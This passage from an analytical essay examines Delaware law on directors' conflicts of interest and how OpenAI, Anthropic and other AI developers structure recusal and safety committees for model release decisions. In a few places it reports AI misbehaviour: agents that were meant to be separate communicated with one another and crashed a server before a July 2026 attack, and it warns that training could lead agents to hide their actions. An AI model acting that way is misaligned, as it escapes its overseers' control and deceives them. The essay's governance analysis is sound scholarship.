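Under Section 365(a), the board must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public benefit, so the hospital's interests would now count. But under Section 365(b) the directors owe the hospital no duty, so it could not sue them for breaching one. The same subsection deems directors to have met their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if the decision was informed and disinterested, and at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

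Under Section 365(c), owning stock, or having some other interest in it, does not alone give a director a conflict in a balancing decision unless it would also do so in an ordinary corporation. Without this rule, a plaintiff could argue that every director who owns stock has a conflict whenever profit and safety diverge, because the director has a financial interest in profit. With it, the PBC form gives stockholders no new ground for demanding that a chief executive who owns shares withdraw.

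The second half of Section 365(c) protects directors who have no conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, their failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court applies the charter's protection from damages.

These protections may not cover the person who makes the final decision on a release. Both subsections refer to directors, but at OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate makes that decision as an officer. A judge might extend the balancing rule to officers, since it would be odd to hold an executive to a duty that conflicts with the board's, but the statute does not settle the point. OpenAI's directors are also a special case, because they must consider only the mission on safety matters.

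### The 2026 ruling on PBC directors

Courts had said very little about Section 365 before *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which Vice Chancellor Cook of the Court of Chancery decided on 29 July 2026. The case concerned a loan to MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower had to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025 or breach the terms of its debt. Glover and Korn (2026) recount in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* that two of its lenders offered help the day before the deadline. They already held about $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its common stock, and one, Tilden Park, had two representatives on the board.

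The lenders proposed $20 million of new money and an option to convert their old debt into shares, at a final price of $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Full conversion would give the lenders about 85% of the company. Tilden Park's two representatives recused themselves when the board approved the outline terms. A committee of three disinterested directors then looked for better offers before approving the deal. Holders of more than half the stock demanded a stockholder vote, and the chief executive and the company's lawyers recommended one, but the company never held it.

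Stockholders with roughly 30% of MPower sued the committee members, and Cook dismissed their claims. Under *Revlon*, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for its stockholders. Cook held that this duty does not bind a PBC's directors. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarises the result as a rule that such directors can and must balance the stockholders' interests with the other two. Cook also held that Section 365(b) protected the committee, because the plaintiffs had not alleged facts suggesting that its decision was uninformed, conflicted or irrational. Two lawyers writing in Law360 say the subsection works like a statutory business judgment rule.

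If other judges follow Cook, an informed and disinterested PBC board could release a risky model or hold back a profitable one with little fear of liability to stockholders. Investors could not easily punish a cautious board for a delay, but the same protection would help a reckless board almost as much.

The outcome could depend on what "informed" means. Glover and Korn report that Cook suggested plaintiffs would have to show, at least under a stricter standard of review, that the board unreasonably failed to learn about all three interests. The MPower plaintiffs had attacked only the search for a better price. Read literally, the suggestion would protect a board that studied the revenue forecasts closely and never looked at the safety tests. Cook may not have meant that, since he had no such board in front of him. A later judge could reasonably hold that ignorance of any one interest is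 enough.

Section 365(c) refers to the absence of a conflict of interest without specifying whose, and Cook noted in a footnote that it could mean the people who made the decision or the whole board. If only the decision-makers count, a board could keep the protection by giving a threshold decision to a disinterested committee, even if the chief executive had an interest in it.

The ruling is a weak basis for predictions about AI. Cook decided on the complaint alone, after the plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they could not show gross negligence. They had not inspected the company's records before suing. His remarks on Section 365(c) were not necessary to the result, and the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree with them. The case also concerned a financing, in which the lenders' gain was clear, and a product release rarely has such an obvious counterparty.

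### When the executive gains something others do not

The simplest benefit that other stockholders do not share is a bonus that the company pays only if the model is released. The nearest cases concern stock options that vest early when a company is sold. Delaware judges have often rejected the argument that early vesting creates a conflict, and in 2013 one called it frivolous. Laster thinks such statements are largely true but too simple. Early vesting pays executives sooner, and it pays them for awards that might otherwise never have vested. This gives them a reason to get the best price in a sale, but it can also give them a reason to prefer a sale when the stockholders would do better without one. A release bonus has the same defect because it pays the executive nothing for a justified delay.

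A stake in a supplier or customer is closer to the conflicts that Section 144 was written for. If the developer signs a contract with a firm that the chief executive partly owns, the statute clearly covers that contract. It might not cover the release itself, even if the release leads to larger orders under the contract.

The statute is broader for controlling stockholders, covering any act that brings them a financial or other benefit "not shared with the corporation's stockholders generally", even if they are not the other party. Older cases also recognise this kind of conflict. PLI (2019), a legal training publisher, explains that a controlling stockholder can have a conflict without standing on both sides of a deal, for example by receiving an extra benefit when all stockholders get the same price. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Special Benefit Rule* gives the example of controlling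 stockholders who receive shares in the merged company when the other owners do not. Section 144 could therefore cover a release if a founder with a majority of the votes also owned a data-centre business, but the founder's shares in the developer alone would not bring the release within the section.

Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, a solar-energy company, shows what an ordinary conflict looks like. Elon Musk ran Tesla, chaired SolarCity and was the largest stockholder in both when Tesla agreed in 2016 to buy SolarCity with Tesla stock. If Tesla paid too much, its other stockholders would lose and SolarCity's stockholders, including Musk, would gain. The Court of Chancery found the merger entirely fair to Tesla's stockholders, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2023. The courts could decide whether the merger was fair because it had two sides and a price they could compare with the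 value of what Tesla received.

Judges have much less basis for applying the fairness test to a release, and even if they applied it, the test would not protect the public, because it covers only fairness to the company and its stockholders. A chief executive with a release-linked bonus could try to meet it by showing that the release was profitable and that the company had sensibly weighed its own legal risks. Proof that the model endangered strangers would matter mainly to the extent that the danger threatened the company. In a PBC, a plaintiff might argue that fairness to the company includes its public benefit, but *Drakes Landing* did not decide that.

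### Three chief executives

Suppose an AI developer incorporated in Delaware is worth $200 billion. Releasing its new model now, rather than after six more months of testing, would add 3%, or $6 billion, to that value. But releasing it early carries a 1% risk of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage and leaves the stockholders with nothing.

The first chief executive owns 2% of the stock, worth $4 billion, and has no other stake. A successful early release would add $120 million to that holding. With a 1% risk of losing everything, the expected gain is about $79 million for the chief executive and $3.94 billion for all stockholders together. Even if the victims of an accident received the company's entire $206 billion, they would be $794 billion short, which at a 1% risk is an expected loss of $7.94 billion. On average, the stockholders therefore gain from the release, but society as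 a whole loses, leaving aside any benefit to customers.

Delaware law would not treat the threshold decision as a conflict of interest, because every stockholder's expected gain is the same 1.97%. Section 365(c) would lead to the same result in a public benefit corporation. The board would have to weigh the victims' interests, but the chief executive could take part and vote.

The second chief executive owns no stock, earns a salary of $1 million and will receive $30 million in cash if the company releases the model by 31 December. In December the safety staff ask for six more weeks of tests. The delay would cost the company $50 million. An owner of 2% of the stock would lose $1 million, while this chief executive would lose $30 million. The stockholders should want the delay if the tests cut the risk of losing the company by even a tenth of a percentage point, because that reduction would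 be worth $200 million to them.

A judge could well find that this chief executive has a material interest, since the award is worth thirty years' salary and no stockholder shares in it. The company could answer that its directors designed the award to speed up releases, as boards often do with incentive pay. That defence would be more convincing for an annual bonus with several targets than for a single payment with a fixed deadline. The company would also have a stronger case if disinterested directors who knew about the award had made the release decision themselves. If the award were in shares instead of cash, a PBC might invoke Section 365(c), but that section has an exception for interests that would be conflicts in an ordinary corporation, so the judge would still have to decide whether the award was a material interest.

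The third chief executive owns 60% of the developer's main compute supplier. The release would lead the developer to buy another $2 billion of computing a year. At a 25% profit margin, the supplier would earn an extra $500 million, and the chief executive's share would be $300 million. The supply contract is an ordinary conflict of interest, and the developer would be wise to have disinterested directors approve it. Whether the release is also a conflict depends on the contract's terms. If the developer has already committed to buying a fixed amount of computing, the release brings the supplier nothing extra. If the developer pays for what it uses, the chief executive has a large personal financial reason to approve the release.

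That interest can also favour caution. If safety monitoring raised computing costs by roughly 20%, as OpenAI estimated for its own monitoring, it would add $400 million to the supplier's orders and $60 million to the third chief executive's annual profit. This person gains both from releasing the model and from adding expensive safeguards to it. Recusal would still make sense, because other directors could not easily tell which motive was behind the chief executive's advice.

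If the third chief executive also held 40% of the votes and ran the developer day to day, he or she would probably count as a controlling stockholder. A usage-based contract could then bring the release itself within Section 144's wider definition, which would subject it to the stricter approval rules for controlling stockholders' deals.

The second executive's $30 million therefore matters under Delaware law, but the $120 million that the first could make from a successful release does not. This is reasonable for law meant to protect stockholders, but it is a poor guide to who should decide whether a model is safe.

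### Companies incorporated elsewhere

The state where a company is incorporated sets its directors' duties, even if its offices are elsewhere. A developer based in San Francisco can therefore come under Delaware law. One incorporated in another state has neither Section 144's safe harbor nor Section 365's balancing rule, and can rely only on its own state's equivalents, if there are any. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so Texas law would govern its directors' duties if it made a similar purchase today.

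The basic answer would probably be the same in most American states. Laster traces the idea that directors serve their own company's stockholders through decisions in New York in 1832, New Jersey in 1875 and Michigan in 1919, and he finds it in American corporate law generally. States are likely to differ on who counts as a controlling stockholder, which approvals protect a conflicted deal and how easily stockholders can sue. A state could also impose a stricter rule requiring recusal from safety decisions, but companies that objected could reincorporate elsewhere, as Laster warned could happen in Delaware.

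### Recusal by choice

A company can require recusal even where the law does not. Its board can give a committee the final decision on releases, and the chief executive must generally obey the committee, because officers are agents of the company as well as fiduciaries.

A charter provision would be a more fundamental change. Laster suggested three ways a willing company could give Meta's critics what they wanted, and each could serve AI safety. A charter can limit the company's purpose, for example to developing models within stated safety limits, so that a plaintiff could ask a court to declare a release outside those limits void. It can restrict the powers of the company and its directors. It can also change the directors' duties, for example by requiring them to weigh the safety of people outside the company.

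A company that writes its own rule can also define what counts as an interest. It could count the first chief executive's 2% stake as an interest, although Delaware law treats that stake as a reason to trust the executive, and require the executive to leave the decision to someone else.

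## What recusal and committee arrangements have AI companies adopted?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both gone further than Delaware law requires, but they rely mainly on safeguards other than recusal. OpenAI has a board committee that can stop a release and does not include the chief executive. Anthropic has a trust that elects part of its board, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The chief executives of both companies still take part in release decisions. In 2019, OpenAI announced a rule closer to recusal, but it applied only to directors.

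### OpenAI's 2019 voting rule

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a partnership that could raise money from investors and pay them a limited return, while the nonprofit's board kept control. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A director with a stake in the partnership could therefore gain from profits that the nonprofit's mission might require giving up.

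OpenAI (2019) announced two rules about directors' financial interests. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners (the investors and employees) and the mission "may conflict". OpenAI's one example was a decision about payouts to investors and employees, but a decision to release a profitable and risky model would also fit.

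This rule was stricter than Delaware law, which generally does not treat ordinary stock ownership as a conflict. Any stake in the partnership disqualified a director from voting, and because the rule used the word "may", nobody had to prove an actual conflict. But as announced, the rule restricted only voting, so a director with a stake could still argue for a release during discussion and supply the forecasts beforehand. It also did not cover stakes in suppliers and customers, or decisions that executives made without a board vote.

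The board had eight members at the time, so at most three could hold stakes. Three directors were employees: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. If those three had held the stakes, the five outsiders would have decided any matter the rule covered. But the charitable foundation of one outsider, Reid Hoffman, was among the investors. He would not have profited personally from its investment, though he might well have cared how it performed. The published wording does not make clear whether he could have voted.

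By November 2023 OpenAI seems to have had a simpler and stricter rule. Fortune (2023) reported that the board had six seats and that no member could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. Such a ban leaves little need for a rule on how directors with stakes may vote. This board briefly removed Altman that month.

It is unclear what happened to either rule after that. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which accompanied its restructuring in October 2025, repeat neither the voting rule nor the ban on stakes. They call for conflict-of-interest policies. OpenAI's policies could retain some version of the 2019 rule, but Not For Private Gain points out that the company has not disclosed their details.

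### A committee without the chief executive

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and chief executive Sam Altman was one of the first members. He therefore sat on the body that was meant to oversee his own company's safety practices. He left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired it since then.

Altman's departure from the committee works like a standing recusal from its deliberations, so nobody has to identify a conflict or ask him to leave the room each time the committee reviews a model. But he or his delegate still makes a decision before that review, and his departure does not stop him from talking to the members or influencing the material they receive.

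OpenAI's board defined the committee's powers in a written resolution dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. Three months later, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left those powers in doubt. A public benefit corporation would have run the business while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in health care, education and science, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The nonprofit would have had no more say over the business than any other minority stockholder.

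The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". Both offices agreed not to object, but only after OpenAI had accepted a list of conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

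### What the 2025 agreements require

A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the conditions most fully, and Delaware's are much the same. Several conditions directly concern safety decisions.

On safety and security issues, Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The duty is in the company's charter and also covers everything that SSC members do in that role.

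Unlike recusal, this rule restricts what directors may consider rather than who may vote. A director who owned shares in the company could still vote on a release if he or she ignored their value, though nobody else can check whether the director did so. Under the rule, nobody on the board can properly argue that a delay would cost too much revenue. The SSC also cannot act to protect the value of the Foundation's own shares, because the Foundation is a stockholder too.

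But the mission can also be a reason to release a model. OpenAI has suggested in the past that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Altman and the company's chief scientist have argued that the future is safer if power is widely distributed. A director who believed this could favour an early release without thinking about money at all, even if they had come to believe it partly because it was profitable.

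Paragraph 9 makes the SSC a committee of the Foundation rather than the company, and requires it to oversee the whole group's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. The company and the Foundation must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, in line with its practice before the restructuring. OpenAI has to give the contract to the attorney general but doesn't have to publish it, so outsiders don't know its wording or the earlier practice it is supposed to preserve.

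The wording matters because a late report or a postponed meeting would delay a release that needs the committee's approval, but would make a release more likely to go ahead if the committee can only halt it. Public evidence suggests that approval is required. Internetua's Ukrainian version of a September 2026 TechCrunch report says the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases models such as GPT-6 Astra. Kolter has also referred in court to the committee's "final review" of models.

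OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the committee a weaker role, in which it may review the chief executive's decision afterward. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, and that the framework does not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment. The contract should prevail if the two conflict, because it binds the company. Still, employees who follow the framework might think the committee's review is optional.

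Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. The chair can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get, plus any other safety information they are given. This separates the chair from the company while still providing information that outside directors often lack. But these rules apply only to the chair, and the other members may sit on both boards.

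The most valuable provision may be paragraph 11 of the memorandum, which lets the committee require safeguards for a release, or halt it, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee can therefore refuse a release without disputing management's reading of the tests. Otherwise, management could avoid the committee's veto by finding that a model had not reached a dangerous level. Nothing in the memorandum lets the committee release a model that management wants to hold back, which seems right if the usual worry is that executives gain from releasing too early.

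Three more paragraphs deal with the people on the boards:

- **Paragraph 14** required at least one more Foundation director, besides the SSC's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year.
- **Paragraph 15** requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. They may not be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment "in the determination of the PBC Board".
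- **Paragraph 16** requires conflict-of-interest policies and three company committees made up solely of independent directors. They cover audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance.

The pay committee could help with safety decisions, because independent directors could refuse to give the chief executive a bonus that depends on a release date. But none of these paragraphs requires the chief executive to withdraw from anything. The board also judges its own members' independence. This test is more lenient than Delaware's safe harbor, under which a stockholder can try to convince a court that the board was wrong about a director.

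### What the committee has done

The best evidence of how the SSC works comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. In testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions it asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

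Kolter's sworn testimony shows that the committee has done more than approve whatever reached it, and he is the person best placed to know. It is hard to tell how much more, because Kolter's account leaves out which models were involved, how long the delays lasted and what worried the committee. A week's delay to finish a test would cost OpenAI little. Management's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

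The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face raised the question of what OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gets to see. Employees had made a series of safety decisions in the weeks before the attack. In May, a team noticed that supposedly separate agents were communicating with one another. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July, after a patch, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these earlier failures, or whether it had any part in the decision to resume.

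The committee's authority seems broad enough on paper, because it covers the "development" of models as well as their deployment. But the strongest power listed in the memorandum is to halt a release, and no release was under way in early July. If OpenAI brings models to the committee mainly for a final review before release, the committee could use all its powers conscientiously and still miss dangerous tests months earlier.

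OpenAI said afterwards that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident. That fits the committee's role, but is slightly awkward if the investigation has to cover the committee's own supervision. According to Internetua, as of early September Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging among other things that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight", the Los Angeles Times reports. The lawsuit may eventually reveal what the committee knew. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls.

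### Overlapping boards

Critics of OpenAI worry most about the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that graded the company a year after the agreements, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom are also directors of the company. The Foundation is supposed to supervise the company, so these nine are largely supervising themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that even well-informed directors acting in good faith would struggle to keep the two roles apart.

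OpenAI has a reasonable answer on safety. Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to serve only the mission on safety questions, as they must at the Foundation. A director who sits on both boards therefore has no competing duties on these questions. Directors who know the company well may also notice problems that an outsider would miss.

But somebody first has to decide what counts as a safety question, and OpenAI has not explained how it interprets the term. A plan to speed up testing before a competitor's launch could be a safety issue or an ordinary business matter, and on business matters the same directors must weigh the stockholders' returns. It also seems unrealistic to expect directors who studied the revenue forecast in the morning to forget it when they discuss a release in the afternoon. The memorandum requires directors on both boards to take annual training on their duties,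 partly from the company's chief compliance officer, but I doubt that training can do much about this.

Another advantage of directors who serve only on the Foundation's board is that investors cannot vote to remove them. Holders of two-thirds of the company's shares can remove the company's directors, up to a third of the board in any 12 months, which gives investors some power over a company director who costs them money.

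The restructuring also gave the Foundation a reason to want rapid growth. Besides a 26% stake, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, it received a warrant for an undisclosed number of extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The stake's valuation implies that OpenAI was worth $500 billion at the time, so the warrant would pay out at roughly $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed. The incentive is probably weaker than a personal bonus, because the committee's members would not receive the shares, but they might still want the Foundation to have more money for its charitable work.

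Some directors have business ties too. Altman is the only employee on the board, so OpenAI meets the independence requirement if independence only means not working for the company. *Not For Private Gain* argues that most directors are still entangled with OpenAI's business in some way. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo reportedly hold shares, and says that Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

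These figures come from a campaign that drew largely on documents in the Musk lawsuit and press reports, and they do not show that anyone approved a bad contract. They matter here because a director with a stake in a supplier may also gain from a release, so recusal from the vote on the supply contract would deal with only part of the interest.

### Part-time members and missing staff

The SSC's members are all part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to supporting them. As of September 2026, the Foundation had hired people to run its grants but had not appointed a chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about safety research, so he was not necessarily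 denying the committee's role, but his answer suggests that the people who examine a model in detail work for the company.

This probably limits the committee more than any gap in its formal powers. A few part-time members cannot repeat a company's tests, so they have to rely on what its staff tell them and notice what is missing. The memorandum partly addresses this by requiring the company to provide, free of charge, the services and personnel that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could therefore ask for a technical team, but if that team came from the company, its members might expect to return to jobs under the executives whose decisions they had been checking.

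### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC, where he would become the second member from outside the company's board. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He has also worked on tests of advanced models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.

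Christiano seems unlikely to be a lenient reviewer. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. His expertise should make it harder for staff to mislead the committee, even by accident, but he is only one part-time member.

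The recusal in the announcement applies to Christiano's government job as a senior technical adviser. He will withdraw from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This prevents an OpenAI director from helping the government assess OpenAI or its competitors, but it also deprives the government of an expert evaluator. It does not require Altman or anyone else at OpenAI to step aside from the company's own decisions.

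The appointment also allowed OpenAI to meet the deadline in paragraph 14. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, which gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only the Foundation, and Christiano joined seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise harsh, accepts that this satisfied the requirement. California's text refers to a "current" Foundation director, which on a very narrow reading might mean someone who was already on the board in 2025, so an existing director would have had to leave the company's board. Delaware's version requires only two directors who are not on the company's board, and OpenAI clearly has those.

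Paragraph 17 requires OpenAI to issue a fully public report on its mission at least once a year but sets no date for the first. OpenAI had published none when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance in September 2026, and it still appears not to have done so by late November. Such a report would be an obvious place to disclose how often the SSC has intervened and what "safety and security" covers.

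### Anthropic's policy

OpenAI's committee reviews decisions about models, while Anthropic's independent trust chooses directors and leaves those decisions to others.

Anthropic's safety framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July. According to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, version 3.0 gave the power of final approval to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the trust then received the approved risk reports and the feedback on them. The outlet is not a strong source, but Anthropic's 2024 policy divided the roles in much the same way. Revisions since version 3.0 could have changed the details. The current version also provides for outside reviewers of the risk reports.

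Having two people approve a model is better than having one, provided that they do not share the same interest. Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders, its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for chief executive Dario Amodei and 242 million for Kaplan as of 30 September 2026, including some stock options. A one-dollar rise in the share price is therefore worth roughly $245 million to Amodei. If Kaplan still has the post, the second approver has almost the same financial stake as Amodei.

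Anthropic's founders have promised to give 80% of their wealth to charity, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Even if Amodei gave away that share of his stock, each $1 increase in the share price would still be worth about $49 million to him personally. Founders may also care a great deal about how much they can give away.

### Anthropic's trust and board

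Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic value but lets it elect and remove Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. A trustee can therefore vote for a cautious director without losing money.

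This removes the conflict from the people who choose the directors, but not from the people who approve a model. The trust also cannot directly dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If the trustees thought he was about to release a dangerous model, they could replace some directors and hope the new board would stop him. That could work against a chief executive who was repeatedly reckless, but it seems too slow to stop a release planned for next week unless the current directors are willing to act.

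The trust may need the founders' agreement to fill a majority of the board's seats. Head Topics, a site that reposts news, describes a seven-member board on which the trust elects three directors by itself and the other stockholders elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which Head Topics expects the founders to control, must consent to this director's appointment or removal.

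The founders own a company, Founder LLC, that will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder still involved gets one vote on how to use that share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety.

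Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need a fully independent nominating committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on the committee. Oddly, the independent trust gives Anthropic the status that lets the chief executive's sister help decide who joins the board. The arrangement is lawful and disclosed, and a founder may be a good judge of who cares about safety, but a director who wanted to stay on the board would have a reason not to annoy the Amodeis.

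Anthropic also has a board committee for safety and risk, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither belongs to Anthropic's management, so the committee is at least formally separate from Amodei. Under Delaware's default rules, a committee of two can act only if both members agree. Either member could therefore block a release if the committee had to approve each one, or prevent a halt if the committee could only order halts. With a third member, no one member could prevent a halt alone.

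Anthropic's summary of this structure on the prospectus cover does not include a rule that would exclude Amodei from a release decision. American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose large transactions with their executives and their policies for approving them. Those disclosures can reveal an executive's interest in a supplier, but they would not usually cover a release decision.

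Anthropic's directors also have a weaker duty than OpenAI's, because they have a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance competing interests even when safety is at stake. The company warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for its mission, which would make it harder for them to complain later. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The public would learn more from such a test than from a promise of caution, which is easy to make while revenue is growing quickly.

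OpenAI's arrangement seems better for stopping a particular release, because the SSC has explicit power to halt it and has apparently delayed several models. Anthropic's arrangement is better in that its trustees do not also sit on the company's board, as most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors do. Combining the two would be fairly simple on paper, since a trust with no financial stake could appoint a committee that had to approve each threshold decision.

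### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers describe their arrangements more vaguely. As Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Google DeepMind promises to build AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity, in words close to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But it belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation whose directors have neither a duty to consider only the mission on safety questions nor a public benefit corporation's duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework left deployment approval to an internal governance body, such as one of the company's safety councils. An internal council can be expert and careful, but its members usually work for the company whose product they are reviewing.

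Meta's 2025 framework left the decision to senior decision-makers, after input from internal and outside experts. The framework that Elon Musk's company xAI published that year assigned particular dangers to employees it called "risk owners". None of these three frameworks had a rule removing executives from threshold decisions in which they had a financial interest. The companies may have adopted such a rule since, or may have one in an internal code of conduct, though such codes normally cover contracts, gifts and outside jobs.

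A board committee would also be a weaker check at Meta or xAI than at OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Musk controls xAI. Either man could recuse himself and leave a decision to directors with no stake in the company, but those directors would know that he could replace them.

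## Who could decide instead of the chief executive?

Recusal improves a threshold decision only if someone better placed makes it instead. That person or body should gain nothing from the release, understand the tests, see what the company's own staff see, and have enough power to make a refusal stick. No candidate does well on all four counts. The people who know a model best usually work for the company that built it, while people with no stake in the company mostly depend on it for information. A rough comparison:

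| Who decides | Freedom from the interest | Technical competence | Access to information | Power to make the decision stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent board committee | Fair, if members own no stock | Usually limited | Good in principle, but mostly through management | Strong, if the board delegates the decision |
| Nonprofit or trust committee | Good, unless the nonprofit owns shares | Depends on a few appointments | Depends on a contract | Strong, if it has a veto |
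| Internal safety officer | Poor | High | Best | Weak, if the chief executive can dismiss the officer |
| Outside assessors | Good, but the developer chooses them and may pay them | High | Whatever the developer agrees to | None at present |
| Public authority | Good financially, but open to politics | Uneven | Mostly voluntary today | Potentially the strongest, with a statute |
| Disinterested stockholders | Poor, because they profit too | Low | Very limited | Strong, if the charter requires their vote |

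### A committee of the company's board

A committee of outside directors is the easiest alternative to set up. Delaware law already lets a board give the committee the final decision, which the company's officers must then obey. Committee members can question employees and read confidential results without a special contract. If the chief executive ignored the committee's refusal, the board could dismiss him or her.

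But the committee's members may also want the release, because companies often pay directors partly in stock, a practice Delaware judges regard as healthy. A company could easily remove this interest by paying the members in cash and barring them from owning its shares. But in an ordinary corporation, the members would still have to judge the release by its long-term value to stockholders.

Directors who are both independent and expert are harder to find. OpenAI's first safety committee, formed in May 2024, had plenty of expertise. According to Observer's *Inside OpenAI’s 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman* (2024), Altman and three other directors sat with the company's chief scientist and the heads of its preparedness, safety systems, alignment and security teams. But after Altman was removed as chief executive in 2023, three of those five employees signed a letter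 threatening to quit unless he returned, and the other two resigned during his absence. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, did not expect Altman's fellow members to have "anywhere close to an equal voice".

That September OpenAI replaced this group with four outside directors. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* lists them as Zico Kolter, the head of Quora, a retired general and a former Sony lawyer. The new committee was far more independent of Altman, but Kolter was its only AI researcher. A company could get closer to having both independence and technical expertise by letting only outside directors vote and giving them a few technical staff whom the directors hire, pay and dismiss themselves.

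### A nonprofit or trust committee

A committee outside the company can refuse a profitable release without breaching any duty to investors, and investors cannot vote it out. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, is close to this arrangement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is independent in this way, but it chooses directors instead of reviewing models.

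The disadvantage of an outside committee is that it sees only what its contract entitles it to see, and its members may not know what else to request. In Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Paul Christiano of the SSC warns that reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful actions) could encourage AI agents to hide what they are doing. Someone with his background would know to ask for the raw training records, while a lawyer or a retired general might accept a summary. Few experts who could do this work are fully independent, because many have worked for a developer, as Christiano did, and some still own its shares.

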